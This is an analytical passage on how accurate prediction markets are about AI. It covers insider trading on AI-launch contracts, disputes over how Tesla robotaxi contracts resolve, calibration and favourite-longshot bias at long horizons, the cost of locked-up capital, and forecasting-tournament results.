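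The first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market came in April 2026. It accused a soldier of using classified information to make $409,881, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026). Earlier penalties came mostly from trading platforms and employers. Kalshi imposed a $20,000 fine and a two-year suspension on a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast over about $4,000 of trades, Fortune (2026) reported. Polymarket says it has referred dozens of wallets to the authorities, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*.

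Semafor contacted more than 100 companies for *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) and found that few had explicit rules on such trading. OpenAI was an exception and had clearly banned such bets before it fired the employee.

### How much of the accuracy comes from insiders

People who only want a good forecast may welcome the leaks. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading "should only increase accuracy", so it helps anyone reading the price even though it hurts other traders. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information for this reason. Macey and Enriques (2026) make the legal case in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*. They argue that stock markets and prediction markets need different rules because stock markets finance companies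 and hold people's retirement savings, while a prediction market's main benefit to society is information.

Other traders can also copy an insider's bet. Finance Magnates describes a suspiciously well-timed bet on American strikes against Iran in June 2025, which a bot and a large trader copied with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. A small leak can therefore move a price a lot. But anyone who knows that bots copy such bets could fake a leak by placing a large bet from a new wallet.

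Leaks may keep honest traders away. Suppose you have studied OpenAI's past releases and think a launch next month is 50% likely, while the price is 40 cents. Buying looks profitable, but the seller may work at OpenAI and know that no launch is planned. Brattle's *Should Prediction Markets Allow Trading On Nonpublic Info* (2026) describes a similar concern, that unclear rules and weak enforcement erode trust in the markets. Losing honest traders would mostly harm early prices, because at that stage insiders have nothing to contribute and the market depends on outsiders' research.

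Estimates of how much insiders trade vary widely with the method. Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket contracts for large, well-timed and profitable bets. They flagged 210,718 wallet-contract pairs, with a 69.9% win rate and about $143 million in unusual profits, or roughly $680 a pair. They say the total is probably an underestimate because the screen ignores sales and small positions. They also accept that some of the patterns may be coincidences. Because the screen selected partly for profit, the win rate doesn't measure what insiders know.

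ACDC's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* looks more narrowly for wallets that bet on few topics and win more than 75% of their long shots, defined as stakes above $2,500 at 35 cents or less. The $40,000 bet on OpenAI's browser, at about 85 cents, wouldn't qualify. A screen for long shots will miss many leaks about product launches, because the public often already expects the launches.

Other research suggests that Polymarket's overall accuracy doesn't depend on insiders. Gómez-Cram and colleagues, whose study crypto.news summarizes, flagged 1,950 accounts that each opened shortly before a single event and went quiet afterward. These accounts' trades moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders' did, but were concentrated in too few events to explain Polymarket's overall accuracy. Gómez-Cram and colleagues attribute that accuracy to an "informed minority" of regular traders.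 A second study covers 588 million trades and, according to its abstract on Hacker News, found that insider trading is unlikely to explain the biggest winners' success.

AI launches could still be an exception, since a few hundred traders often set the price and many employees know the date. *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, a City AM article by one of the researchers behind the informed-minority study, reports that markets correctly forecast 78% of company earnings results a day ahead, compared with 62% for analysts. Earnings announcements are much like model launches in that staff already know the answer. However, the result doesn't show whether the markets' advantage came from leaks or from newer public information, and one day is a very short lead.

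A market's Brier score depends on how long before resolution the price is taken. Suppose a release contract stands at 40 cents for three months, then rises to 90 cents in the last six hours because employees are buying. If the model comes out, the early price scores 0.36 and the late one 0.01. Both scores are correct, but only the first measures how well the market forecast the release, because by the time of the second the company had made its decision and employees were trading on it.

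### What an insider could know about AGI

In the documented cases, the inside knowledge covers days or weeks. Prosecutors say the AlphaRaccoon trades ran for about seven weeks, from 15 October to 4 December 2025. Even that information was provisional, since the complaint, according to Courthouse News, describes new bets after Google's internal data showed a different person in the lead. Similarly, an OpenAI employee who had seen an early schedule for Astra would have had outdated information in August, when the company's own tests slowed the release.

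Nobody has a comparable document about AGI in 2029. A researcher at a leading company may know the scores of an unreleased model or the size of the next training run, and might reasonably raise a forecast from 44%, Kalshi's April price for an OpenAI announcement by then, to 50% or 55%. Someone who knows a launch date can raise a forecast from 40% to nearly 100%. The researcher's smaller advantage also takes years to pay off, and colleagues with the same data may disagree about what it means. Insiders therefore have little reason to correct the price of an AGI contract, and the accuracy they bring to launch contracts is almost no evidence that AGI prices are accurate.

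But lawyers, press staff and business partners would probably know about a planned AGI announcement weeks ahead. Nechepurenko reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date, and the AGI announcement contracts are worded this way. Polymarket's contract has so little money in it that a single employee could move the price sharply.

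If traders expected such a leak, a quiet market would become informative too. Suppose the chance of an announcement in December is 12%, and insiders would visibly move the price beforehand 60% of the time. If the price hasn't moved by the last moment before an announcement could come, the chance falls to about 5%:

(0.12 × 0.4) / (0.12 × 0.4 + 0.88) ≈ 0.05

If firings and prosecutions cut the chance of a visible leak to 20%, seeing no leak lowers the estimate only to about 10%. Better enforcement would make the market fairer but its last-minute prices less informative. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that open trading helps expose insiders, according to Stephanie's *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (2026). Exposing them more often would deter more employees from trading.

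If Greg Brockman's remark in September about having reached AGI was spontaneous, no colleague could have traded on it in advance. An executive who planned such a remark would have a stronger advantage than any ordinary insider, because they could buy Yes at 12 cents before making it.

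## Robotaxi and driverless-car launches

Driverless cars are a common example of people expecting too much of AI. Elon Musk, who has cars to sell, has been giving dates for self-driving Teslas for a decade, and Electrek's *Elon Musk said to bet on Tesla delivering Robotaxi in June* tells readers they are "way better off betting against" whatever date he names. His missed promises count against the markets only if traders believed him. In the second half of June 2025, when Musk was promising a robotaxi service in Austin that month, Polymarket's price for a driverless one was 14%.

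### Promises and forecasts

In December 2015, Musk said Tesla would have "complete autonomy" in about two years (DSHR's Blog, *Tesla's Robotaxi Revolution!*, 2025). In 2019, he told investors that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. He reasoned that the cars already existed, because every Tesla built since October 2016 supposedly had the hardware to drive itself and needed only software (Hetzner, *Tesla's robotaxi service launched last week*, 2025). In January 2025, he promised that a paid service would launch in Austin in June (Mathews, *Elon Musk says Tesla paid robotaxi service launching in Austin in June*, 2025). The service opened on 22 June.

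Forecasters on Metaculus were more cautious than Musk from the start. *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015), posted just after his two-year promise, had almost the same deadline. The community gave it a 35% chance, and it resolved No. *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take* (Metaculus, 2022) was about a rush-hour ride in a self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco. Forecasters gave that a 1% chance, and it also resolved No.

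Forecasters have also been too pessimistic. In Metaculus' *When will WeRide begin testing their autonomous and fully driverless taxis*, the median forecast was that the Chinese company would begin driverless tests in California in June 2025, but it began in April 2021. Only 13 people had made forecasts, and starting a test is much easier than running a taxi service. Three questions are too few to tell whether forecasters tend to be optimistic or pessimistic, but the crowd didn't share Musk's confidence on any of them.

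### Prices and outcomes

Most of the market contracts concern Tesla. Its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), requires a human to watch the road. "Unsupervised" FSD would remove that requirement. Several of Manifold's contracts refer instead to level 4 on a scale from the engineering body SAE International. A level 4 car does all the driving within certain areas or conditions and needs no human on standby, while a level 2 car still needs a human to supervise.

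| Contract | About six months before the deadline | About three months before | A month or less before | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, driverless Tesla taxis before July 2025 | no record | no record | 14% (second half of June) | almost certainly No |
| Polymarket, the same before August 2025 | no record | no record | 21% (30 June) | almost certainly No |
| Polymarket, unsupervised FSD by end of 2025 | 59% (30 June) | no record | no record | almost certainly No |
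| Manifold, level 4 Tesla by end of 2025 | 7% (July) | no record | no record | almost certainly No |
| Manifold, unsupervised FSD for owners in Texas and California by end of 2025 | no record | 13% (September) | 10% (mid-December) | almost certainly No |
| Kalshi, Tesla robotaxi service released to the public by end of 2025 | 79% (28 May) | 80% (about September) | no record | unclear |
| Manifold, driverless taxis in ten cities by January 2025 | no record | no record | 73% (about December 2024) | unclear |

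The three Polymarket prices come from Electrek. The Manifold prices come from the markets *Will Tesla release a full level 4 autonomy*, *Will Tesla achieve unsupervised FSD in 2025?* and *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi*. A later contract, Polymarket's *Tesla launches unsupervised full self driving (FSD) by...?* (2025), implies that Tesla did not release unsupervised FSD in 2025. On 12 January 2026, its traders gave a 29% chance of a release by March and a 44% chance by June, which would make no sense if Tesla had already released the feature.

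In all five contracts whose outcome is nearly certain, the event did not happen, so the prices could have been too high but not too low. Only the contract on unsupervised FSD was priced above 50%, at 59%.

The earliest prices for the five contracts averaged about 23%. If every price had been correct and the events independent, the chance of all five resolving No would also have been about 23%. But the events were closely linked, because one breakthrough at Tesla could have caused most of them. That raises the chance of five No resolutions towards 41%, the chance that the likeliest event would not happen. So these contracts are weak evidence that traders were too optimistic.

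The evidence for overoptimism depends heavily on how Kalshi settled its vaguely worded contract. Trusted Local News' *Is the Tesla robotaxi public release coming soon?* reported the 79% price, and by about September Quiver Quantitative reported 80%. If Kalshi settled the contract No, adding the 79% price would cut the 23% to about 5%, and traders would look clearly too hopeful. If Kalshi settled it Yes, its traders were right.

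The contracts also overrepresent Tesla, because Musk's promises made people want to bet on it. The contract on ten cities covers any company, and its 73% price suggests that traders could doubt Tesla while expecting other companies' driverless taxis to spread quickly.

Traders had put less than $500,000 into the contract when Musk called its 14% price a "money-making opportunity". The total passed $7 million within two weeks and eventually reached $11.9 million, according to Accrue's *Will Tesla launch a driverless Robotaxi service before July?*. One account spent roughly $50,000 on 420,000 Yes shares, at an average of about 12 cents each. Yes was worth about 2 cents on the last day, so if Musk's fans brought much of the new money, other traders were willing to bet against them. Anyone who had bought No at 86 cents stood to make 16% in less than two weeks.

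Traders seem to have been more optimistic about longer deadlines. Molla reports in *After Tesla earnings, prediction markets think unsupervised FSD is less likely* that Polymarket's price for unsupervised FSD by the end of 2025 had been high until the June launch. It later fell to its lowest point after an earnings call on which Musk said the company had "clarity" about achieving the feature. The probabilities on Manifold's Tesla markets, which as a group had almost no predictive skill at first, were also low by the second half of the year.

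Some bets on driverless cars are still open. The programmer John Carmack has bet Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the website Stack Overflow, that fully autonomous cars will be in commercial use in major cities by 2030. Gary Marcus and Nathan Young have a bet on how Tesla's progress compares with Waymo's, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025).

### The employee in the passenger seat

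Tesla's first robotaxi riders in Austin paid a flat fee of $4.20 (Condon, 2025, *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*). The driver's seat was empty, but a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat. Sherwood News describes a video in which the employee presses a button on the screen to stop the car because a delivery truck ahead is reversing towards the parking spot the car is heading for. The software apparently hadn't detected that the truck was reversing.

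Polymarket's rule might have allowed that employee. It accepted a human in the car for emergencies if the person wasn't "physically positioned to take control", and gave a safety driver in the driver's seat as an example of someone who was. Electrek argued that the employee broke the rule because they had a finger on a kill switch. But the contract also excluded "invite-only testers", and Tesla had chosen its riders, so traders could predict a No without deciding what the employee's role was. Hetzner reproduces a post from the day after the launch that describes the odds as "plummeting".

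Manifold's *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?* resolved the same way for a different reason. In May, a trader had predicted that the launch would be "exquisitely ambiguous". The market's creator ruled on 3 July that the employee was a safety driver and called the choice of seat "the thinnest cover imaginable". The creator did not decide whether the invited riders were a closed testing group. That was the clearest ground for a No on Polymarket, where the employee's presence might not have been enough.

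One trader objected that Tesla had promised only a "pilot launch", so the service had started as planned. On 1 July, after the deadline but before the market's creator had ruled, Yes still traded at 10%. Traders were by then betting only on what the creator would decide.

Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025) included rules on backup drivers, fixed routes and remote control to avoid such problems, but nobody had thought of an employee monitoring the car from the passenger seat. After months of debate, the market's creator decided that the answer depended on what the employee's button did. If it made the car brake at once to avoid a crash, a human was supervising and the car wasn't level 4. If it only requested a stop when safe, the car could still qualify.

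That market was still open in May 2026, more than eight months after its deadline. Its price had risen from 4% in October to 9%, although the creator had recently called the case for No "stronger than ever". The creator planned to presume No if Tesla hadn't become more open about human supervision by 22 June. Traders betting on No would earn very little for waiting, so the 9% probably overstated the chance of a Yes.

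Kalshi's 2025 contract, *Tesla robotaxi public release this year?*, paid if Tesla had "released its robotaxi service to the public", with the outcome verified from Tesla. Its short rule didn't mention employees or invitations. The price was 68% around early August, according to Barchart, and 80% some weeks later. In early September, a Manifold user noted that anyone now seemed able to use the service, not just selected people. Tesla had also moved some of its safety monitors into the driver's seat, which would count against it on most other contracts but isn't mentioned in Kalshi's rule.

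Kalshi's separate contract on unsupervised driving, *UFSD*, has much stricter terms. Tesla or Musk must call the system full self-driving, or something equivalent, and it must work on public roads without human supervision. An empty driver's seat can satisfy the second condition, but not if a licensed driver must be present and watching. Kalshi's later terms for a robotaxi service in Florida exclude monitors "in any seat of the vehicle who can take control", which would have ruled out the Austin arrangement if the employee's button counted as control.

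Stricter rules can require data that a company may not publish. Manifold's *Will Tesla have driverless ride-hailing in the US by end of year?* required 10,000 rides without an observer in the car, and it resolved No in January 2026. Months earlier, its creator had planned to estimate the number of rides if Tesla didn't publish it. The creator argued that insisting on an official figure could produce a No even if everyone believed Tesla had succeeded. One forecaster refused to trade under that plan because he wanted to know in advance which source he had to match, however flawed it was. Whoever writes a contract on the arrival of AGI must also choose between a source that everyone can check and a judgement closer to what people want to know.

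### Why deployment can lag

A car that drives well on most trips may still be far from ready to drive alone. In January 2025, Musk praised crowd-sourced data showing that Tesla's newest software went 724 highway miles between critical interventions, up from 85 about half a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025). An improvement of that size on a benchmark would probably settle most contracts. But human drivers have a non-fatal crash only about once every 500,000 miles, according to the creator of Manifold's level 4 market. If the distance between interventions kept growing 8.5-fold every six months, it would reach 500,000 miles in about another 18 months. The comparison is rough because not every intervention prevents a crash.

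Proving that a car is safe takes longer still. If a fleet drives N miles without a crash, we can be 95% confident that its true crash rate is below about 3/N per mile. To show that its cars crash no more than once every 500,000 miles, the fleet would have to drive 1.5 million miles without a crash. Fatal crashes happen about once every 100 million miles, so the same test for them would take 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Commenters on Manifold estimated that Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 650,000 miles in Austin by the end of 2025, and that Tesla had 45 of them there in early 2026. At 100 miles a day each, those cars would need 11 months to drive 1.5 million miles.

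Regulators can delay a service even if the software is ready. In May, traders on Polymarket put the chance of Tesla robotaxis in California by June 2026 at 12.5%. Polymarket's commentary attributed the low odds to missing permits. The state required 50,000 supervised miles before permitting driverless service, and Tesla had reported none in 2025. Wharton's *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (2018) describes a challenge that the forecasting firm Good Judgment ran in 2017 and 2018. Its questions on autonomous cars covered regulation, a lawsuit between Waymo and Uber, and accident levels in California. Even a good forecast of what the software could do would not have answered most of those questions.

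Liability gives companies another reason to wait. While a human supervises, the company can argue that the human should have prevented a crash, but it loses that defence when the car runs without a supervisor. Tesla faced a series of lawsuits over its driving software before the Austin launch, according to Fortune.

Waymo also has to buy cars and fit them with expensive sensors. Musk planned to avoid this expense by using cars that Tesla's customers had already paid for. But Tesla's service grew slowly. In March 2026, a commenter on Manifold reported that at most a handful of cars in Austin ran without a safety monitor. In June, Sherwood News reported that Tesla's new Cybercabs, which were built as robotaxis, were accumulating without picking up passengers. Tesla planned a launch event for them in Austin late that summer, according to its *Cybercab Launch Event Sweepstakes Terms* (2026).

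The software's limits probably explain why Tesla kept monitors in its Texas cars. Regulation doesn't explain it, because Tesla was already allowed to run those cars, and a shortage of cars can't explain much of the company's delay. A month after launch, Elias Martinez, who tracks the software's performance, argued that it was nowhere near safe enough to do without monitors (Fortune, 2025). The Tesla contracts therefore reflect slow progress on a hard technical problem as well as slow deployment, and they don't show that deployment always disappoints. AI companies sell most of their products over the internet, without needing cars or road permits, and respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated how fast those companies' revenue would grow.

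### Demonstration, deployment or announcement

The mathematics olympiad was a demonstration in which a system had to succeed only once, and failing one problem did no harm. A robotaxi has to carry passengers safely on almost every trip for years. The olympiad is the better comparison for a contract that defines AGI as a system that passes a fixed set of tests. Robotaxis are closer to a contract that requires AI to do most people's jobs in practice, which could take years to pay out even after a very capable system exists.

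Kalshi's 2025 robotaxi contract is the one in this section most similar to the contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI, since it also relied on the company concerned for verification. But Tesla had to offer rides that people could take, whereas OpenAI would only have to make a statement. The slow spread of driverless cars is therefore a poor reason to sell an AGI announcement contract. A better reason would be that companies often avoid making clear claims that others could hold them to.

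Musk gave an example of this in November 2025, when he said that Tesla believed it had autonomy solved, "or within a few months of having unsupervised autonomy solved". A buyer of a contract on Tesla *announcing* full autonomy could have cited the first half of the remark as an announcement. The creator of Manifold's level 4 market saw the remark as an apparent admission that Tesla hadn't solved autonomy by August.

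## Whether accuracy on short AI questions carries over to distant dates

Most of the surviving prices for olympiad medals, benchmark scores and robotaxis date from the six months before a deadline, while Kalshi's 44% for an AGI announcement by the end of 2029 dates from more than three and a half years before. People know less about such distant events. Traders also have to leave their money in the market for longer, which can make a price differ from the true probability even if they judge the event correctly.

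### Early prices sit too close to 50%

Le's study of 429,000 contracts up to the end of 2025 provides the most detailed evidence on distance. He sorted Kalshi's trades by subject, size and time left before the contract closed, from under an hour to over a month, and fitted the recalibration formula separately to each of the 216 groups. The average slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 beyond a month. Prices just before closing therefore needed almost no correction on average, while early prices were too close to 50%, with long shots too expensive and favourites too cheap.

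Some of that rise could come from comparing different contracts, because a contract on tonight's temperature has no price from two months ago. Le checked this with 2,859 contracts traded at every stage from over a month before closing to the last day. The slope for politics still rose, from 1.34 on the last day to 1.63 at the longest distance, and the slope for sport rose from 0.89 to 1.37. The results for crypto and weather were erratic because few of their contracts last that long.

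In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) found the same pattern on Intrade, a former prediction exchange, using more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets that each lasted over a month. Prices were fairly well calibrated near the end of a market. But more than 100 days before the end, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by between 4.7 and 10.9 percentage points, according to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*.

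Biased prices can still be more accurate than other forecasts. The same paper cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange for election bets, with 964 polls from five American presidential elections. The market was closer to the result than the polls 74% of the time, and it was clearly more accurate more than 100 days ahead. But elections have fixed dates and long histories, and AGI contracts take much longer than 100 days to settle.

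The bias doesn't always shrink as a market nears its end. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied contracts on each day's highest temperature in ten cities. Two days ahead, unlikely temperatures were about one point too expensive. Six hours ahead, traders were overconfident instead, and outcomes priced between 75 and 95 cents were about 10 points too expensive. Le's weather slopes change in a similar way, from 1.20 more than two days ahead to below 1 in the last two days.

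Qiu and Qiu also tested whether a correction learned from past prices improves later ones. They fitted a flexible curve to prices up to the end of May 2026 and applied it to July's contracts. The scores improved only slightly, and the improvement could easily have been chance. Since the correction helped so little with the same kind of contract two months later, using slopes from elections or sport to correct an AGI price is much more speculative.

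### One price and nine corrections

Le's slopes for trades made more than a month before closing would change an AGI price of 13 cents as follows, assuming that the intercept is zero:

| Subject | Kalshi slope | 13 cents becomes | Polymarket slope | 13 cents becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1.74 | 3.5% | 1.34 | 7.3% |
| Politics | 1.73 | 3.6% | 1.08 | 11.3% |
| Weather | 1.37 | 6.9% | no estimate | no estimate |
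| Crypto | 1.36 | 7.0% | 1.07 | 11.5% |
| Finance | 1.20 | 9.3% | no estimate | no estimate |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 13.9% | no estimate | no estimate |

Applying the average Kalshi slope of 1.32 to a price of 13 cents gives a 7.5% chance. Eight of the nine slopes are above 1, so if AGI contracts behave like most others, a price of 13 cents overstates the chance. But the size of the correction depends on which subject AGI resembles. Le suggests that political prices stay near 50% because traders with strong, opposing convictions keep betting against each other, and that description fits AGI too. One could equally argue that a company announcement is closer to entertainment, which covers awards and media events.

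The data can't settle that argument. Le's study has no AI category for Kalshi trades, and it puts Polymarket's technology launches in a large leftover group that he didn't analyse. His model also predicted poorly when he hid a whole subject, although it did fairly well when he hid one of the 216 groups at a time, explaining about 72% of the variation in their slopes.

Slopes differ widely even among political contracts. For contracts on the Trump administration, the slope ranged from 0.54 to 1.64 depending on the time left. A price of 13 cents implies a probability of 26% at the lower slope and 4% at the higher one. Trade size also matters, at least on Kalshi, where the slope was 1.19 for political trades of a single contract and 1.74 for those of more than 100. About half of the variation between groups looked like estimation error once Le allowed for the fact that trades on the same event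 tend to be right or wrong together.

Another problem is that Le's longest group has no upper limit, so a trade made five weeks before closing counts the same as one made three years before. Few trades can have been very early. His Kalshi data start in July 2021, so a trade with 1,300 days to run could appear only if someone made it before mid-June 2022. For Kalshi's political trades of two to ten contracts, the median time to closing was about two months.

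Page and Clemen's results also extrapolate poorly to longer horizons. Caleb Maresca's *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* extended their fitted curve to two years and got errors of more than 30 percentage points for events with a true chance of 5% or 95%, which he considers implausible. The bias evidently can't keep growing as fast as it does over the first few months, but these data don't show where it levels off.

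The slope hardly matters for prices near 50%. Kalshi's 2029 price of 44 cents would become 40% with the politics slope and stay at 44% with the entertainment slope. The intercept, which shifts all prices up or down, matters much more. Le found intercepts of up to about 0.5 in absolute value for politics. Combined with the politics slope, an intercept that large would turn 44 cents into 29% or 52%, depending on its sign. Correcting the 2029 price therefore requires knowing whether traders are generally too hopeful about AI, which can't be learned from another subject's slope.

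Buyers' returns offer another measure of the bias. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that people who bought long shots on Polymarket and held them until the market settled lost about 36% on average, while buyers of favourites gained about 2%. If buyers of a 13-cent AGI share had the same average loss as long-shot buyers, the share would be worth about 8 cents. That average loss could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 61%, so the share could be worth between 5 and 11 cents.

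The same long shots had gained 5% to 7% on their purchase price five minutes, an hour and a day after they were bought. Part of that gain may come from trades at outdated prices. But if the gain is real, people can profit from an overpriced share by selling it quickly. A trader might buy an AGI share at 13 cents, hoping to sell it at 20 after the next big model release, without thinking an AGI announcement is likely.

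### What it costs to wait

A price can also stay too high because correcting it isn't worth the wait. Suppose that a contract runs for five years and everyone knows the event won't happen. A No share will certainly pay a dollar, but a trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere would pay only 82 cents for it today:

1 / 1.04⁵ ≈ 0.82

Buying No at 82 cents is a bet against Yes at 18 cents. If enthusiasts will pay 18 cents for Yes, traders who want 4% a year have no reason to bet against them, so the price can stay near 18 cents even if the event has no chance of happening. When traders want that return, 18 cents is a ceiling on the price of such an event, and the price will be lower if there are few enthusiasts.

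Polymarket had a contract very close to this example, on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) reports that No cost only about 96 cents for months. A buyer of $1,000 of No would have earned about 4.2%, but the money would have been locked up for most of the year. The 4-cent Yes price reflected the return traders wanted for that wait, rather than a belief that the chance was 4%.

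When Yes is priced low, the cost falls mainly on sceptics, because they buy No, which costs far more. If a Yes contract costs 13 cents and the true chance is 15%, a buyer of Yes expects to earn about 15% on the stake. If the true chance is 11%, the price is wrong by the same amount, but a buyer of No pays 87 cents for a contract worth 89 and expects to earn about 2%. Traders therefore put more money into correcting a Yes price that is too low than one that is too high.

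Page and Clemen worked out which traders would stay away. In their model, a trader who values money today β times as much as money at settlement won't trade at price p if their estimate of the chance, q, lies in this range:

1 − (1 − p)β < q < pβ

With a price of 13 cents and β at 1.1, the range runs from 4.3% to 14.3%, which is almost nine points below the price but just over one point above it. Someone who thinks the chance of an AGI announcement is 5% would stay out of this market, so the price wouldn't reflect that opinion.

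That is the effect when traders want about 10% for the wait. Waiting cost traders much less on Polymarket's contract on 2026. When the price was 12 cents on 3 June, a buyer of No would have earned almost 14% by the end of the year if OpenAI announced nothing, or about 25% a year. A trader who wanted only 4% a year should have bought No unless they thought the chance of an announcement was at least 10%. At that rate, locked-up money can explain about 2 of the 12 cents.

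The effect is larger for Kalshi's 2029 contract. Without interest on positions, a trader who wants 4% a year has no reason to trade at 44 cents if they put the chance anywhere between 35% and 51%. But even a range that wide can't explain why the three Kalshi prices imply the same chance, about 13%, in each year. If every price were as far above the true chance as these traders would tolerate, the true chances would be 12.5% by the end of 2026, 20.7% by the end of 2027 and 35.1% by the end of 2029. The implied chance for each year after 2026 would fall to about 9.5%, but it would still be almost the same every year.

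Gebele and Matthes estimated the return that Polymarket's traders required, using contracts where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. This return averaged between about 3% and 7% a year, depending on how they drew the upper edge of the prices. These near-certain contracts were underpriced by about 1.7 points more for every 100 days they had left to run, and the cost of waiting explained between 48% and 88% of that trend. However, Gebele and Matthes left out contracts whose prices later reversed sharply, which makes the remaining favourites look safer than they were at the time.

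Correcting for the wait hardly improves the forecasts. In the sample, prices from the last month before resolution had a Brier score of 0.032, and those from more than 180 days before had a score of 0.107. The correction improved the second score only to 0.106. Most of the loss of accuracy probably comes from traders knowing less about distant events, and a higher interest rate wouldn't fix that.

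### Which venues pay interest

Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since October 2024, at 3.25% in February 2026. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on selected events. None of the 13 events on its March 2026 list was about AGI; all were about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine. Manifold's traders can't invest mana outside the site, but a long-term bet still stops them from using that mana on other questions.

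The interest Kalshi pays makes its 2029 price a clearer guide to only some traders' beliefs. Someone who could earn 4% elsewhere has no reason to trade if they put the probability between about 42% and 45%, given Kalshi's 3.25% interest. Without interest, that range would be 35–51%. For someone who would otherwise buy stocks and expects them to return 10% a year, the range is still about 29–56% with interest. These figures are approximate because Kalshi pays interest on a position's current value, so the amount paid rises and falls with the contract price.

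Polymarket's selective payments might even make its AGI price less accurate. A trader can collect 4% with little risk by holding both Yes and No in one of the listed events. Gebele and Matthes point out that traders may then demand a higher return before they put money into other contracts, though they don't yet see a clear sign of this in the data.

Polymarket also lets traders take money out early in some markets where exactly one of several outcomes can win. Someone who holds No on two of three candidates is sure to collect a dollar, plus another if the third candidate wins. Polymarket lets them exchange the two No shares for a dollar in cash and a Yes share in the third candidate. In these markets, shares in almost certain outcomes trade closer to a dollar. A single yes-or-no contract on OpenAI offers no such exchange, so a sceptic's money stays locked up unless they sell.

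Interest payments on market positions began too recently for real data to show how much they help over several years. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* therefore uses 400 simulated markets, each with ten AI traders, on events with a true chance of 5% or 95%. Extending the wait from four days to two years moved prices only 0.72 points further from the true chance, compared with about 6 points in theory. Paying interest removed about 83% of that effect and raised the share of wealth that traders kept in the market from 17% to 62%.

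Those results probably understate the problem for AGI. Each simulated trader had seen 200 random draws, enough to estimate the true probability fairly precisely, and nobody has comparable evidence about AGI. Maresca also removed cautious traders from the experiment because they rarely entered the market in early trials.

If the cost of locking up money were the main reason early prices are too close to 50%, Kalshi's prices should need smaller corrections than Polymarket's. Beyond a month, they need larger ones in all three subjects that Le could compare. The test is rough because some of his Kalshi trades predate the interest payments and the two venues have different fees and users. Gebele and Matthes did find that near-certain prices are closer to a dollar on Kalshi, but Le excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95, where the cost of locking up money is easiest to see. That cost therefore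 seems to explain a price of 4 cents better than one of 13 or 44.

### What forecasters missed over three years

Few AI contracts have run long enough to test traders over several years, but one large tournament has tested forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They forecast and debated in four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

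By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about AI performance, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
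| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI on all four questions. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, compared with 0.36 for Manifold's price from early 2022.

Sceptics' reluctance to lock up their mana may have kept Manifold's price high, so its better score doesn't show that its traders were better forecasters. The same reluctance would make an AGI price too high.

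The tournament's participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Both technologies depend on building expensive equipment, as robotaxis do. The same people could be too cautious about test scores and too hopeful about deployment, so no single correction would have fixed their forecasts.

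Individual participants did no better than an algorithm that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Combining the forecasts helped a lot, but even the median didn't beat the trend. Extending a trend requires past values, such as benchmark scores, so it can't be done for an announcement of AGI. Predicting no change would be right about such an announcement every year until it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this rule did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

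### Good short-term forecasters and distant dates

Even if traders' skill fades with distance, those who are right about next year might still give the best forecasts for 2040. To examine a version of this idea, the tournament's organizers divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. More accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

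A reader therefore can't choose between long-run views by asking who did best on the short questions. Forecasting skill may still help with distant dates, but nobody can check yet because the outcomes for 2100 are unknown. The evidence is also limited because many of the questions concerned subjects such as energy and weapons, and someone who was right about the price of hydrogen may have no special insight into AI. But the AI Digest's survey, which covered only AI, had a similar result for beliefs about 2030.

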